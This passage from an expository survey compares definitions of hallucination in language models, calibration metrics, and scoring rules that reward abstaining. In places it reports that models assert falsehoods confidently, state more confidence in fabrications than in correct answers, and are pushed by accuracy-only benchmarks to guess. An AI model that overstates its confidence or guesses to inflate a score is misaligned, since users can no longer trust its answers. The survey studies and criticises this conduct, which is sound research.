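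Benton answers with experiments in which researchers described someone who had broken a rule by accident and asked whether that person had broken it. Roughly half of the participants said no. When asked whether the person had *unintentionally* broken the rule, participants uniformly said yes. People seem to deny the violation to avoid blaming someone blameless. This weakens any argument that someone broke no rule because she did nothing blameworthy, but it does not establish that the rule requires knowledge.

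The dispute is unresolved. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, argues that the rules people actually embrace and enforce do not require even truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* describes several views on which the standard varies with context, so that some settings require knowledge and others only a justified belief. This idea is attractive for judging language models, because a guess that would be harmless in a pub quiz could be reckless in an answer about the dose of a drug.

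Evaluators can deal with lucky guesses without settling the dispute, because Williamson and Lackey both reject them and even Weiner's norm comes with a requirement for evidence. A test that gives full marks for every correct answer, however the model reached it, is therefore more lenient than any of these proposals. The choice of norm matters more for well-founded errors. If a model relied on a normally reliable source and got the answer wrong, Lackey would pass it, while Williamson and Weiner would only excuse it.

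### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Researchers who study text generation first approached unsupported claims through tasks that supply a source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) examined systems that reduced BBC news articles to a single sentence. They used the term "hallucination" for any part of a summary that the article did not support. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material in the article, and an *extrinsic* one adds material that the article does not contain.

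One article reported that the Conservatives had chosen Zac Goldsmith as their candidate for mayor of London. One system called his likely rival, Sadiq Khan, a "former London mayor". This was an intrinsic hallucination, because the system had wrongly combined names and terms from the article. Another system correctly placed the election in 2016, which was an extrinsic hallucination because the article never mentioned the year.

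Maynez and colleagues collected summaries of 500 articles from four systems, along with the journalists' own, and had three annotators mark the hallucinated words in each of the 2,500 summaries. For each system, between 73% and 79% of the summaries contained words that all three annotators had marked, as did 76.9% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists' summaries contained extrinsic hallucinations in 73.1% of cases, more than those of any system.

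The journalists' additions were probably true, though Maynez and colleagues presumed this without checking, but over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. A test of support alone would therefore have rated journalists who added background similarly to systems that mostly made things up. Intrinsic error rates did separate the two groups, at 7.4% for the journalists and between 16.9% and 19.9% for the systems.

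The researchers also tried an automatic measure, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. Its scores correlated at 0.43 with human judgements of support and only 0.26 with judgements of factual correctness. They warned that such a measure is easy to game, because a summary that copies the article's first sentence will always follow from the article.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, extended the two categories to dialogue, translation and other tasks. They define an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source. For example, if the source gives 2019 as the year US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine, a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. The source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic hallucination, such as a sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19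 vaccine in the summary of an article that never mentions China. They stress that extrinsic hallucinations are not always errors.

Maynez and colleagues define "intrinsic" differently from Ji and colleagues. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them, and a journalist who writes "President Obama" in the summary. They class this as intrinsic because both elements come from the article. Ji and colleagues' definition requires the output to contradict the source. Nothing in the article contradicts the phrase, so it is not intrinsic under that definition.

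Ji and colleagues use *faithfulness* for agreement with the source and *factuality* for agreement with the world. They point out that other researchers treat the source as the standard of fact, which makes the two terms equivalent. The terms can also become equivalent when there is no source document. Ji and colleagues found that researchers working on question answering often treated world knowledge as the source, so an unfaithful answer was a false one.

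### True but unfaithful claims

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, give an example of a claim that is true but unfaithful to its source. If a passage states that water has a smell, then "water is odorless" is a hallucination by their definition. They are concerned with tasks where the model is supposed to work from the passage, and a model that silently corrects the passage has failed at such a task. Someone summarising a witness's statement, for example, should not fix the witness's mistakes.

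Some departures from a source are acceptable, though, so Bao and colleagues use three labels. A hallucination is *benign* if world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it. Other clear hallucinations are *unwanted*. A case is *questionable* if people would disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

*FaithBench* divides the unwanted cases into intrinsic ones, which the passage contradicts, and extrinsic ones, which the passage does not support and which are also not factual. This also changes the meaning of "extrinsic", since Ji and colleagues allowed an extrinsic hallucination to be true. The claim about water is hard to label under this scheme. World knowledge supports it, which suggests "benign", but the passage contradicts it, which suggests "intrinsic". The choice depends on whether the reader would welcome the correction.

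The choice of labels affected how models ranked. Bao and colleagues had people label summaries written by ten models current in 2024, concentrating on passages where automatic detectors disagreed. Each summary received the worst label given to any part of it. The percentages are the shares of each model's summaries that contained a hallucination.

| Model | Unwanted only | Rank | Unwanted, questionable or benign | Rank |
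|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 1 | 65.6% | Joint 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% | 2 | 62.3% | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 4 | 83.6% | Joint 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.5% | 5 | 65.6% | Joint 2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell behind because 21.3% of its summaries contained benign hallucinations and nothing worse. A user who wants a strict record of the document would be right to penalize these, but one who wants a helpful explanation might prefer them. Annotators also found the middle labels harder to apply. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for summaries that were clearly consistent or clearly unwanted, but only 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category and benign cases counted as consistent. These figures all come from deliberately difficult passages, so they are weak evidence of how often the models hallucinated in ordinary use.

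### HalluLens and the training data as a source

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop using "hallucination" for factual error and reserve it for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or training data. It calls a hallucination intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data and the input neither supports nor refutes it.

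Suppose that in December 2024 a user asks when the latest Summer Olympics took place. A model whose training data end in September 2023 answers 2021, the year of the Tokyo Games. This is false because the Paris Games took place in 2024, but it is not a hallucination in Bang and colleagues' sense, since it agrees with the model's training data. If the model describes the stock of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, that answer is an extrinsic hallucination.

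They also give an example of a true hallucination in which a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris". This example is less clear-cut than the one about water because, although the Games were in Paris, that is the wrong answer to a question about what the document says.

Separating the two problems is useful in practice because they need different remedies. A model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less without knowing any more. Giving it newer documents would correct the answer about Tokyo.

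Of all these definitions, this one comes closest to describing claims made without warrant, because a model has no grounds for a claim that nothing in its training or input supports. But Bang and colleagues do not count an answer as a hallucination if *any* part of the training data supports it. By their definition, a model that repeated a conspiracy theory from a single web page would not be hallucinating, though hardly anyone would think its grounds adequate.

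Measuring extrinsic hallucination is also awkward because outsiders usually cannot inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. When they need questions beyond any training data, they ask about things they have invented, which is a good solution. On the Wikipedia questions, however, "inconsistent with the training data" in practice means "inconsistent with Wikipedia", and a test of factuality could use the same standard. The scores therefore separate extrinsic hallucination from factual error less clearly than the definition does.

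### How failing to answer became a hallucination

In all the taxonomies above, a hallucination conflicts with some body of information or goes beyond it. A 2023 survey by Huang and colleagues widened the meaning of faithfulness to include following the user's instructions. Two taxonomies from 2025 do the same, so they classify some irrelevant answers as hallucinations.

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations into 11 types, grouped under factuality and faithfulness. Two of the faithfulness types concern instructions. In a *task type inconsistency*, the model does a different job from the one requested, such as removing duplicates from a list of numbers it was asked to add up. In a *task requirement inconsistency*, the output has the wrong format, length, subject or tone. *HAD* therefore classifies an answer on the wrong subject, which is irrelevant in the ordinary sense,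 as a hallucination.

An output can be classed as a hallucination for breaking a requirement without containing any false or unsupported claims. Under Xu and colleagues' labelling criteria, such an output should otherwise agree with the input and with general knowledge about the world. They deliberately collect accurate text as examples of hallucination and train models to detect it.

Their test set has 1,124 hallucinated examples. Of these, 142 break an instruction about the type of task or its requirements, 95 leave out information from the input, and 197 are repetitive, incomplete or disjointed. These three groups make up 39% of the hallucinated examples, and an output can belong to any of them without containing anything false or unsupported. The proportion reflects how the researchers built the set, not how often models fail in these ways.

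Programs also detect some types better than others. Xu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of cases that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Their largest detector scored 84.8 out of 100 for baseless additions and 47.1 for broken task requirements. Giving it passages from Wikipedia raised its score for invented entities from 81.5 to 98.0, and for errors in connecting facts from 26.9 to 52.2. Such passages should help much less in detecting that an answer is too long.

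In this taxonomy, an addition to the source counts as *baseless information* only when the task requires strict adherence to the input. If a user asks the model to correct the spelling in a sentence about a barking dog, and the model adds a squirrel, the addition is baseless. A story or a long answer to an open question may properly contain new material, and the restriction avoids treating such additions as faults.

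Xu and colleagues count outdated answers as hallucinations. One of their examples of a factual recall error is the reply "Barcelona" when asked where the footballer Lionel Messi plays now. *HalluLens* would not count the same reply as a hallucination if the model's training data ended before he left the club.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, go further. They write F(q) for the set of acceptable responses to a query q, and define a hallucination as any response outside that set:

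LLM(q) ∉ F(q).

Every unacceptable answer is then a hallucination. A *factual hallucination* contains a false statement. A *faithfulness hallucination* does not follow at least one instruction in the query, even if all its statements are correct. A *logical inconsistency* contains contradictions or faulty reasoning.

Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks when Joe Biden took office as president and whom he defeated. They class the response "Biden secured the Democratic presidential nomination in 2019" as a faithfulness hallucination because it addresses neither part of the question. The response is also false, since he won the nomination in 2020, so the example doesn't isolate irrelevance very well. A response that correctly gives the date of his inauguration but omits his opponent is also a faithfulness hallucination, though to a lesser degree, so the category includes incomplete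 answers as well as irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues also list "topic deviation" under logical inconsistencies, so an answer that strays from the topic could go under either heading.

A definition of "hallucination" this broad can be useful. A user who receives a useless answer may not care which rule it broke, and a developer may want one program that catches every kind of failure. But knowing only that an output is a "hallucination" then gives the developer little idea what to do next, because a false claim needs a fact-check and an irrelevant one needs another look at the question. A model's "hallucination rate" could also fall under such a scheme just because the model got better at keeping to a word limit.

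Li and colleagues also have a category, *procedural hallucination*, for answers that are right by luck. Every statement in such an answer is true, but the model reached it through bad reasoning or without a proper basis in its training data. The answer would violate Williamson's norm for similar reasons.

The formal definition of procedural hallucination, however, is too broad. It requires that every statement s in the response belong to D, the set of true statements, and that no single item x in X, the facts in the training data, support s. Suppose the two dates needed to work out George Harrison's age at his first solo album came from separate documents, neither of which supports the answer on its own. A response that combined the dates correctly would meet the definition, even though the model's reasoning was sound.

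Some definitions of hallucination also include confidence. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) introduce hallucination as stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence. That description excludes true answers and might also exclude hesitant errors.

### The same five answers under five taxonomies

Suppose a user gives a model the invented passage about the Eiffel Tower and tells it to answer from the passage alone. The model's training data contain the correct dates. The first two answers below respond to a question about when work finished, and the other three to a question about how long it took. Bao and colleagues designed their labels for summaries, but the definitions also apply to these answers.

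| Answer | Ji and colleagues | *FaithBench* | *HalluLens* | *Loki's Dance of Illusions* | *HAD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "On 31 March 1889." (true, absent from the passage) | Extrinsic | Benign, if the reader welcomes it | Intrinsic | Faithfulness | Baseless information |
| "On 14 July 1889." (false, absent from the passage) | Extrinsic | Unwanted, extrinsic | Fits both intrinsic and extrinsic | Factual and faithfulness | Baseless information |
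| "Four years." (false, copied from the passage) | None | None | None, but a factuality error | Factual | Factual error or none |
| "Just over two years." (true, contradicted by the passage) | Intrinsic | Benign or intrinsic | Intrinsic | Faithfulness | Contradiction with the input |
| "It is a wrought-iron tower." (true, in the passage, irrelevant) | None | None | None | Faithfulness | Task requirement inconsistency |

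The true date is a hallucination in every column, but a different kind in each. Ji and colleagues call it extrinsic because the passage does not mention the day. Bang and colleagues call it intrinsic in *HalluLens*, where the term covers material that the input does not support as well as material that it contradicts. The false date fits both that definition and their definition of extrinsic, which covers claims that the input can neither support nor refute.

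Three of the schemes do not classify the answer "Four years" as a hallucination. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* classifies it as a factual hallucination because it is untrue. The *HAD* taxonomy does not clearly classify it either way. Its general definition of a factuality hallucination covers anything that conflicts with reality, but its labelling criteria apply only when the task calls for accuracy about the real world, and here the user asked for an answer from the passage.

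The remark about wrought iron is a hallucination only under the definitions in the last two columns. A researcher who compared hallucination rates across tests built on these definitions would be comparing different things: false answers, answers that go beyond a document, and answers that miss the point.

The entries in the table hardly depend on whether the model's claim is warranted. If the model had guessed 31 March instead of recalling it, no entry would change, because the date is in the training data and the "procedural" category in *Loki's Dance of Illusions* applies only when the information is missing from that data. A model can have access to good grounds for a claim without using them. Lackey's second condition rules out such assertions, but none of the five taxonomies has a definition that would reliably identify them.

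## Unjustified confidence, calibration and abstention

A claim can be unwarranted simply because the speaker makes it too firmly. Outsiders cannot easily inspect a model's grounds for a claim, but they can often get the model to attach a probability to it. Anyone who knows the correct answers can then check whether the probabilities roughly match how often the claims are correct.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

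A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence p, a proportion p of the answers it gives at that level are correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p.

A weather forecaster meets the same standard if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. An evaluator sorts the N answers into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

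ECE = Σ (n_g ÷ N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|,

where n_g is the number of answers in group g and the sum runs over all the groups. The best possible value is 0.

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no groups. Write p_i for the confidence in answer i, and let y_i be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)².

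Lower is better here too. Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get six right.

| Model | Confidence in its 6 right answers | Confidence in its 4 wrong answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 100% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 90% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, so its calibration error is 0. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.24. Model B assigns 100% confidence to every answer, which is 40 points too high. Model C's confidence is 10 points too low on the answers it gets right and 10 points too high on the ones it gets wrong.

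A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence does not separate its correct answers from its wrong ones at all. Model A has the lowest calibration error of the three, but its confidence does not help a user decide which answers to trust. A user who kept only the answers Model C gave with more than 50% confidence would have six correct answers and no wrong ones.

The Brier score reflects both abilities. When every answer in a group has the same confidence, the group's average squared error splits exactly into

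(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

The first term is miscalibration. The second is large when a group mixes right and wrong answers, and zero when they are all right or all wrong. Model A's 0.24 comes entirely from the second term. Model B has the same 0.24 plus 0.16 for overconfidence. Model C has 0.01 for miscalibration and zero for the second term.

Researchers also use the *AUC* (area under the curve) to measure only how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Models A and B score 0.5, which is chance level, and Model C scores 1.

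Calibration error also depends on how the evaluator groups the answers. Putting all ten of Model C's answers in one group would lower its ECE from 0.10 to 0.02, because its average confidence is 58% and its accuracy is 60%.

### Why it pays to report one's true probability

Suppose a model's real probability of being right is q, but it reports p. Its expected Brier penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

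The last term does not depend on what the model reports, and the first is smallest when p = q, so the best policy is to report the true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

Squaring the difference between p and the outcome prevents a model from lowering its expected penalty by exaggerating its confidence. If the penalty were the absolute difference, a model with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.48 if it said 60%, but only 0.40 if it said 100%.

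Calibration error can also reward uninformative confidence scores. Model C could reduce its ECE to 0 by reporting 60% confidence in every answer, but its scores would no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score would worsen from 0.01 to 0.24, which is one reason some researchers prefer the Brier score when they train models to state their confidence.

### Three places to get a confidence figure

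These formulas take the probability as given. Evaluators get it in three main ways, which can disagree about the same answer.

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. *CalibraRL* (2026) takes the average over the T tokens of the answer as the model's confidence:

confidence = (1 ÷ T) × Σ P(token t | the question, the documents and the earlier tokens).

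Measuring a model's confidence from its token probabilities requires no extra prompts or answers, but the result describes a string of words rather than a claim. A model that is confident of a date may divide its probability between "31 March 1889" and "the last day of March 1889", so each wording gets a lower probability than the date itself. Averaging across tokens can also hide uncertainty. If an answer has ten predictable tokens at 99% and one token for the day at 20%, the average is 92%.

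Another method avoids the problem of wording by asking the model about its own answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows a model its answer in a fresh chat, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probabilities the model assigns to the two option letters. Moon treats the result as a raw signal that must be adjusted against answers of known correctness before it can be used as a probability of being correct.

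Training can distort token probabilities. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and note that later training can disturb this calibration. Moon tested four families of open models and found that overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 9.3 percentage points higher after training on preferences than at the previous stage.

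The second source of a confidence figure is agreement between repeated answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed its best-known form, *semantic entropy*, in 2024. They grouped answers with the same meaning, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes their target as confabulations, meaning arbitrary wrong answers. In the simplest version, if a share s_k of the answers falls into group k,

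semantic entropy = −Σ s_k ln s_k.

Ten answers that all mean 31 March have an entropy of 0, whatever their wording. If eight mean 31 March and two mean 14 July, the entropy is 0.50. If all ten give different dates, it is 2.30.

Entropy describes the whole set of answers, so in the second case it is the same whichever date the model finally gives. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) instead measures confidence in an answer by the size of its group, so confidence would be higher for 31 March than for 14 July.

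Agreement between repeated answers reveals some errors better than others. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. Semantic entropy detects this kind of variation. But when they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the right answer is 1. With only two different answers, the entropy cannot exceed 0.69, and a model that said 2 every time would have an entropy of 0.

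The third source is the model's stated confidence, such as "90% sure". Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked models from four open families how confident they were in their answers. The AUC was between 0.28 and 0.36, worse than chance, because the models tended to express more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers.

The result depends partly on the questions. Besides common facts, Mason and Anand asked about true but unlikely ones, such as the cube-shaped droppings of wombats, and about plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. Confidence was highest on the plausible inventions. A set with fewer misleading questions could give a different AUC. The AUC of 0.28 also means that the stated confidence carried information, because reversing the scale would give 0.72, though the same reversal may not work elsewhere.

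Token-level uncertainty did better on the same test, with an AUC of 0.757. But it failed on citations, where the models' uncertainty was lower for invented references than for real ones.

### Why none of these figures measures truth

All three figures come from the model. The world affects them only through what the model has learned or has in front of it.

Mason and Anand consider a question about what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded on mitochondrial decay. The study exists in one possible world but not in another. A given model that sees only the question will produce the same probabilities in both worlds. Mason and Anand use this to prove that no such model can reliably answer in the first world and abstain in the second, since it would need to give each response more than half the time.

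The proof is sound as an argument about confidence figures, because a figure that would be the same whether or not the study exists cannot establish that it does. But the proof sets too strict a standard for honesty. It holds the model fixed while the world changes, though if the study existed, the model might have been trained on it. And someone who has never heard of Dr Yamamoto can honestly say so whether or not the study exists.

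If a model's training data repeat a misconception often enough, the model assigns the wrong answer a high probability, gives it consistently when asked again, and says it is sure. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, to make the point that a wrong answer need not be a random guess.

Comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it is right does test that confidence against the facts, but only across a set of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 90 are right. Fifty are about history, and all of those are right. The other fifty are about drug doses, and forty of those are right. The model is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, yet 90% is too high for the answers about doses, where it is right only 80% of the time. Its accuracy might be lower still on doses for children.

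Even perfect calibration does not show what grounds a model has for a particular claim. As in the lottery case, a model can be well calibrated when it denies that obscure people have won Nobel Prizes, yet have no information about any of them.

Kalai and colleagues add that calibration error does not measure how often a model is wrong. A model that always expresses 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0 if all its answers are wrong, and the worst possible error if they are all right. They make this point about Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions whose makers described calibration error as indicative of hallucination. Low confidence is a useful warning, but some readers will ignore it, so it may be better to withhold low-confidence answers.

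### A scoring rule that makes abstention worthwhile

On most tests, abstaining gives a model a lower expected score than guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores more than abstaining on average whenever p is above zero. If two models have the same knowledge but only one guesses when it is unsure, that one will tend to rank higher.

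Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models still state falsehoods confidently after developers have tried to train the habit out of them. (They have a separate, statistical explanation of how the errors first arise in pretraining.) Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question and to score as follows:

- a right answer earns 1 point;
- "I don't know" earns 0;
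- a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points.

A model with a probability p of being right then expects to earn

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

by answering. This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Both sides contain −pt, so the condition reduces to p > t. Answering pays only when the model is more than t confident.

The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 points at 75%.) If models A, B and C from the earlier example each follow the rule using their own confidence, they earn these average scores per question.

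| Threshold | Penalty | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 3 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.60 |

Accuracy does not distinguish the three models. At a confidence threshold of 75%, Model A's confidence is too low on every question, so it abstains throughout. Model B loses more on its four errors than it gains on its six right answers. Model C answers only the six questions it gets right. At 95%, Model C's small miscalibration would start to lower its score. It reports 90% confidence in answers that are always right, so even Model C would abstain on everything and score 0.

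Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call a question with a stated scoring rule an *open rubric* in the later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They show that the penalty for wrong answers is equivalent to giving 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, since subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives back the original scores. The reward for abstaining is easier to understand, because someone offered 75% of the marks for leaving a question blank can see that a guess is worthwhile only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

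This version also connects the rule to the Brier score. Suppose a model reports confidence p and the test uses every threshold from 0 to 1 in turn. The model answers when t is below p, and collects t when it is above. Averaged over all the thresholds, a right answer earns p + (1 − p²) ÷ 2 and a wrong one earns (1 − p²) ÷ 2. With y as 1 or 0 as before, both cases fit the formula

(1 + y) ÷ 2 − (p − y)² ÷ 2.

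Averaged over many questions, this equals a term for accuracy minus half the Brier score. Moon notes that, in general, proper scoring rules are mixtures of such threshold scores. A score with a single threshold therefore tests the decision whether to answer at that threshold, while the Brier score tests it across the whole range of thresholds.

Stating the confidence threshold for answering matters as much as penalising errors. If a test penalises errors without saying by how much, a model that often abstains may score lower than one that guesses more, merely because its rate of abstention suits a different penalty. When the threshold is given in the question, one model can in principle get the best score at every setting, by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when it is unsure and the penalty is high.

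### Benchmarks that give nothing for "I don't know"

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks, most of them from two popular leaderboards, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The nine included the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a software fix passes its tests.

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model scores replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" could score lower than a helpful-sounding fabrication. The instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that has some issues, such as hallucinations.

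Kalai and colleagues chose a small sample of ten benchmarks for their influence. Some tests in wider use allow uncertain answers. In one test of social bias, a Christian and a Muslim run from a bombing, and the correct answer to who probably planted the bomb is "I don't know".

A comparison of two OpenAI models illustrates the effect on rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong over three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. When the 2026 study added an open rubric, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini because the rubric indicated when to guess.

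The same study tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method for reducing hallucinations. Four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) each answered the SimpleQA questions twice. Each model gave its first answer if it judged the two consistent, and otherwise abstained. Under ordinary scoring, the method reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would reject it. Under open rubrics, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, where the instructions forbade abstaining, the model instead used its second attempt to pick the better answer.

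Without this method, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher.

In *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary of the 2025 work by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. That is true, but avoiding hallucinations is easier than abstaining on the right questions. Kalai and colleagues themselves point out that a database of questions and answers, with a calculator attached, would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else.

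### Objections to stated thresholds

The proposal works only if models act on the threshold, and Moon found that small open models barely do. Moon tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four model families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a one-line instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

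Changing the threshold did almost nothing by comparison. Raising it from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line in place and by 5.5 points without it. On up to 40% of questions, the worst checkpoint made decisions that no fixed belief could explain, such as declining to answer at a low threshold but answering at a higher one.

Moon tested whether the models failed to follow the rule only because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. The prompt gave a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct, and the rule, then asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. Even a model that responded to the threshold smoothly, without a sharp cut-off, could score about 0.22.

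This is good evidence that a high abstention rate does not show that a model is estimating its chance of being correct. It is weaker evidence against the proposal, because the four larger models in the 2026 study did abstain more as the threshold rose, and a test should expose a model's failure to follow its instructions. But larger models do not follow thresholds closely either. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

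*I-CALM* (2026) uses payoffs stated in the prompt to improve a finished model's behaviour without redesigning any benchmark. According to Moon's account of the results, models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Moon interprets this to mean that whether a prompt rewards abstention may matter more than the size of the reward.

A developer can also decide whether the model answers by computing a confidence figure and applying the threshold outside the model. Raising the threshold then never produces more answers. Moon tried this method with the probabilities of the option letters. When Moon adjusted the probabilities on the test questions, the method clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%. When Moon adjusted them on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the calibration did not carry over, and the method did worse than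 the line at a threshold of 75%.

Other objections concern what the rule leaves out, and Kalai and colleagues concede several of them. Right, wrong and "I don't know" do not cover every reply. "The Eiffel Tower dates from the late 1880s" is a true and useful answer, but a grader who wants the exact day has no obvious category for it. The rule penalizes a date that is wrong by a day as much as one that is wrong by a century. It also counts a long biography with one mistake as an error, unless the evaluator first splits it into claims.

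There is no neutral way to choose the confidence threshold t, because the harm from an invented answer ranges from very little, for the expansion of an acronym, to a possible death, for the weight limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues accept that the thresholds will be somewhat arbitrary and argue that stating them is at least fair. That seems right for ranking models, but it doesn't help a hospital decide which threshold to use.

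The rule also rewards probable answers whether or not the model has good grounds for them. A model that says an obscure person has not won a Nobel Prize, only because very few people have, will pass any threshold it is likely to face. The rule discourages unwarranted answers only when they are too likely to be wrong.

### The AA-Omniscience "hallucination rate"

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a widely reported measure of guessing. The benchmark has 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no documents or search tools, and they are prompted to answer only if they are confident. An AI judge marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

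The benchmark's *hallucination rate* is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all replies that were not correct:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is not the share of a model's answers that are false, although its name suggests it is. The two invented models below were each asked 100 questions and gave no partially correct answers.

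| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 40 |
| Incorrect | 8 | 12 |
| Not attempted | 2 | 48 |
| Hallucination rate | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% | 12 ÷ 60 = 20% |
| Share of attempted answers that were wrong | 8 ÷ 98 = 8% | 12 ÷ 52 = 23% |
| Correct minus incorrect | 82 | 28 |

Model D has four times the hallucination rate of Model E, but it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, Model D would score higher at every threshold. The hallucination rate does reflect a real difference, because Model D almost always answers when it lacks the right answer, while Model E usually abstains.

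Model D's hallucination rate doesn't show that it is badly calibrated or that it was guessing. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, is 95% sure of each answer, and gets 95 right. It is perfectly calibrated and has followed a rule of answering only when at least 90% sure. Its hallucination rate is still 100%, because all five replies that were not correct were wrong answers rather than abstentions. Artificial Analysis describes the rate as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have refused, but only someone who already knows the correct answers can judge that the model should have refused.

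Results from the original tests show why the hallucination rate should be read alongside other measures. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. Haiku gave far fewer wrong answers, about 22 per 100 questions compared with GPT-5's 49. But if we ignore partially correct answers, 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's, so a user had roughly equal reason to doubt any single answer from either model.

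Jackson and colleagues also publish a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. A model that always abstained would score zero, and only three of the 36 models they first tested scored higher.

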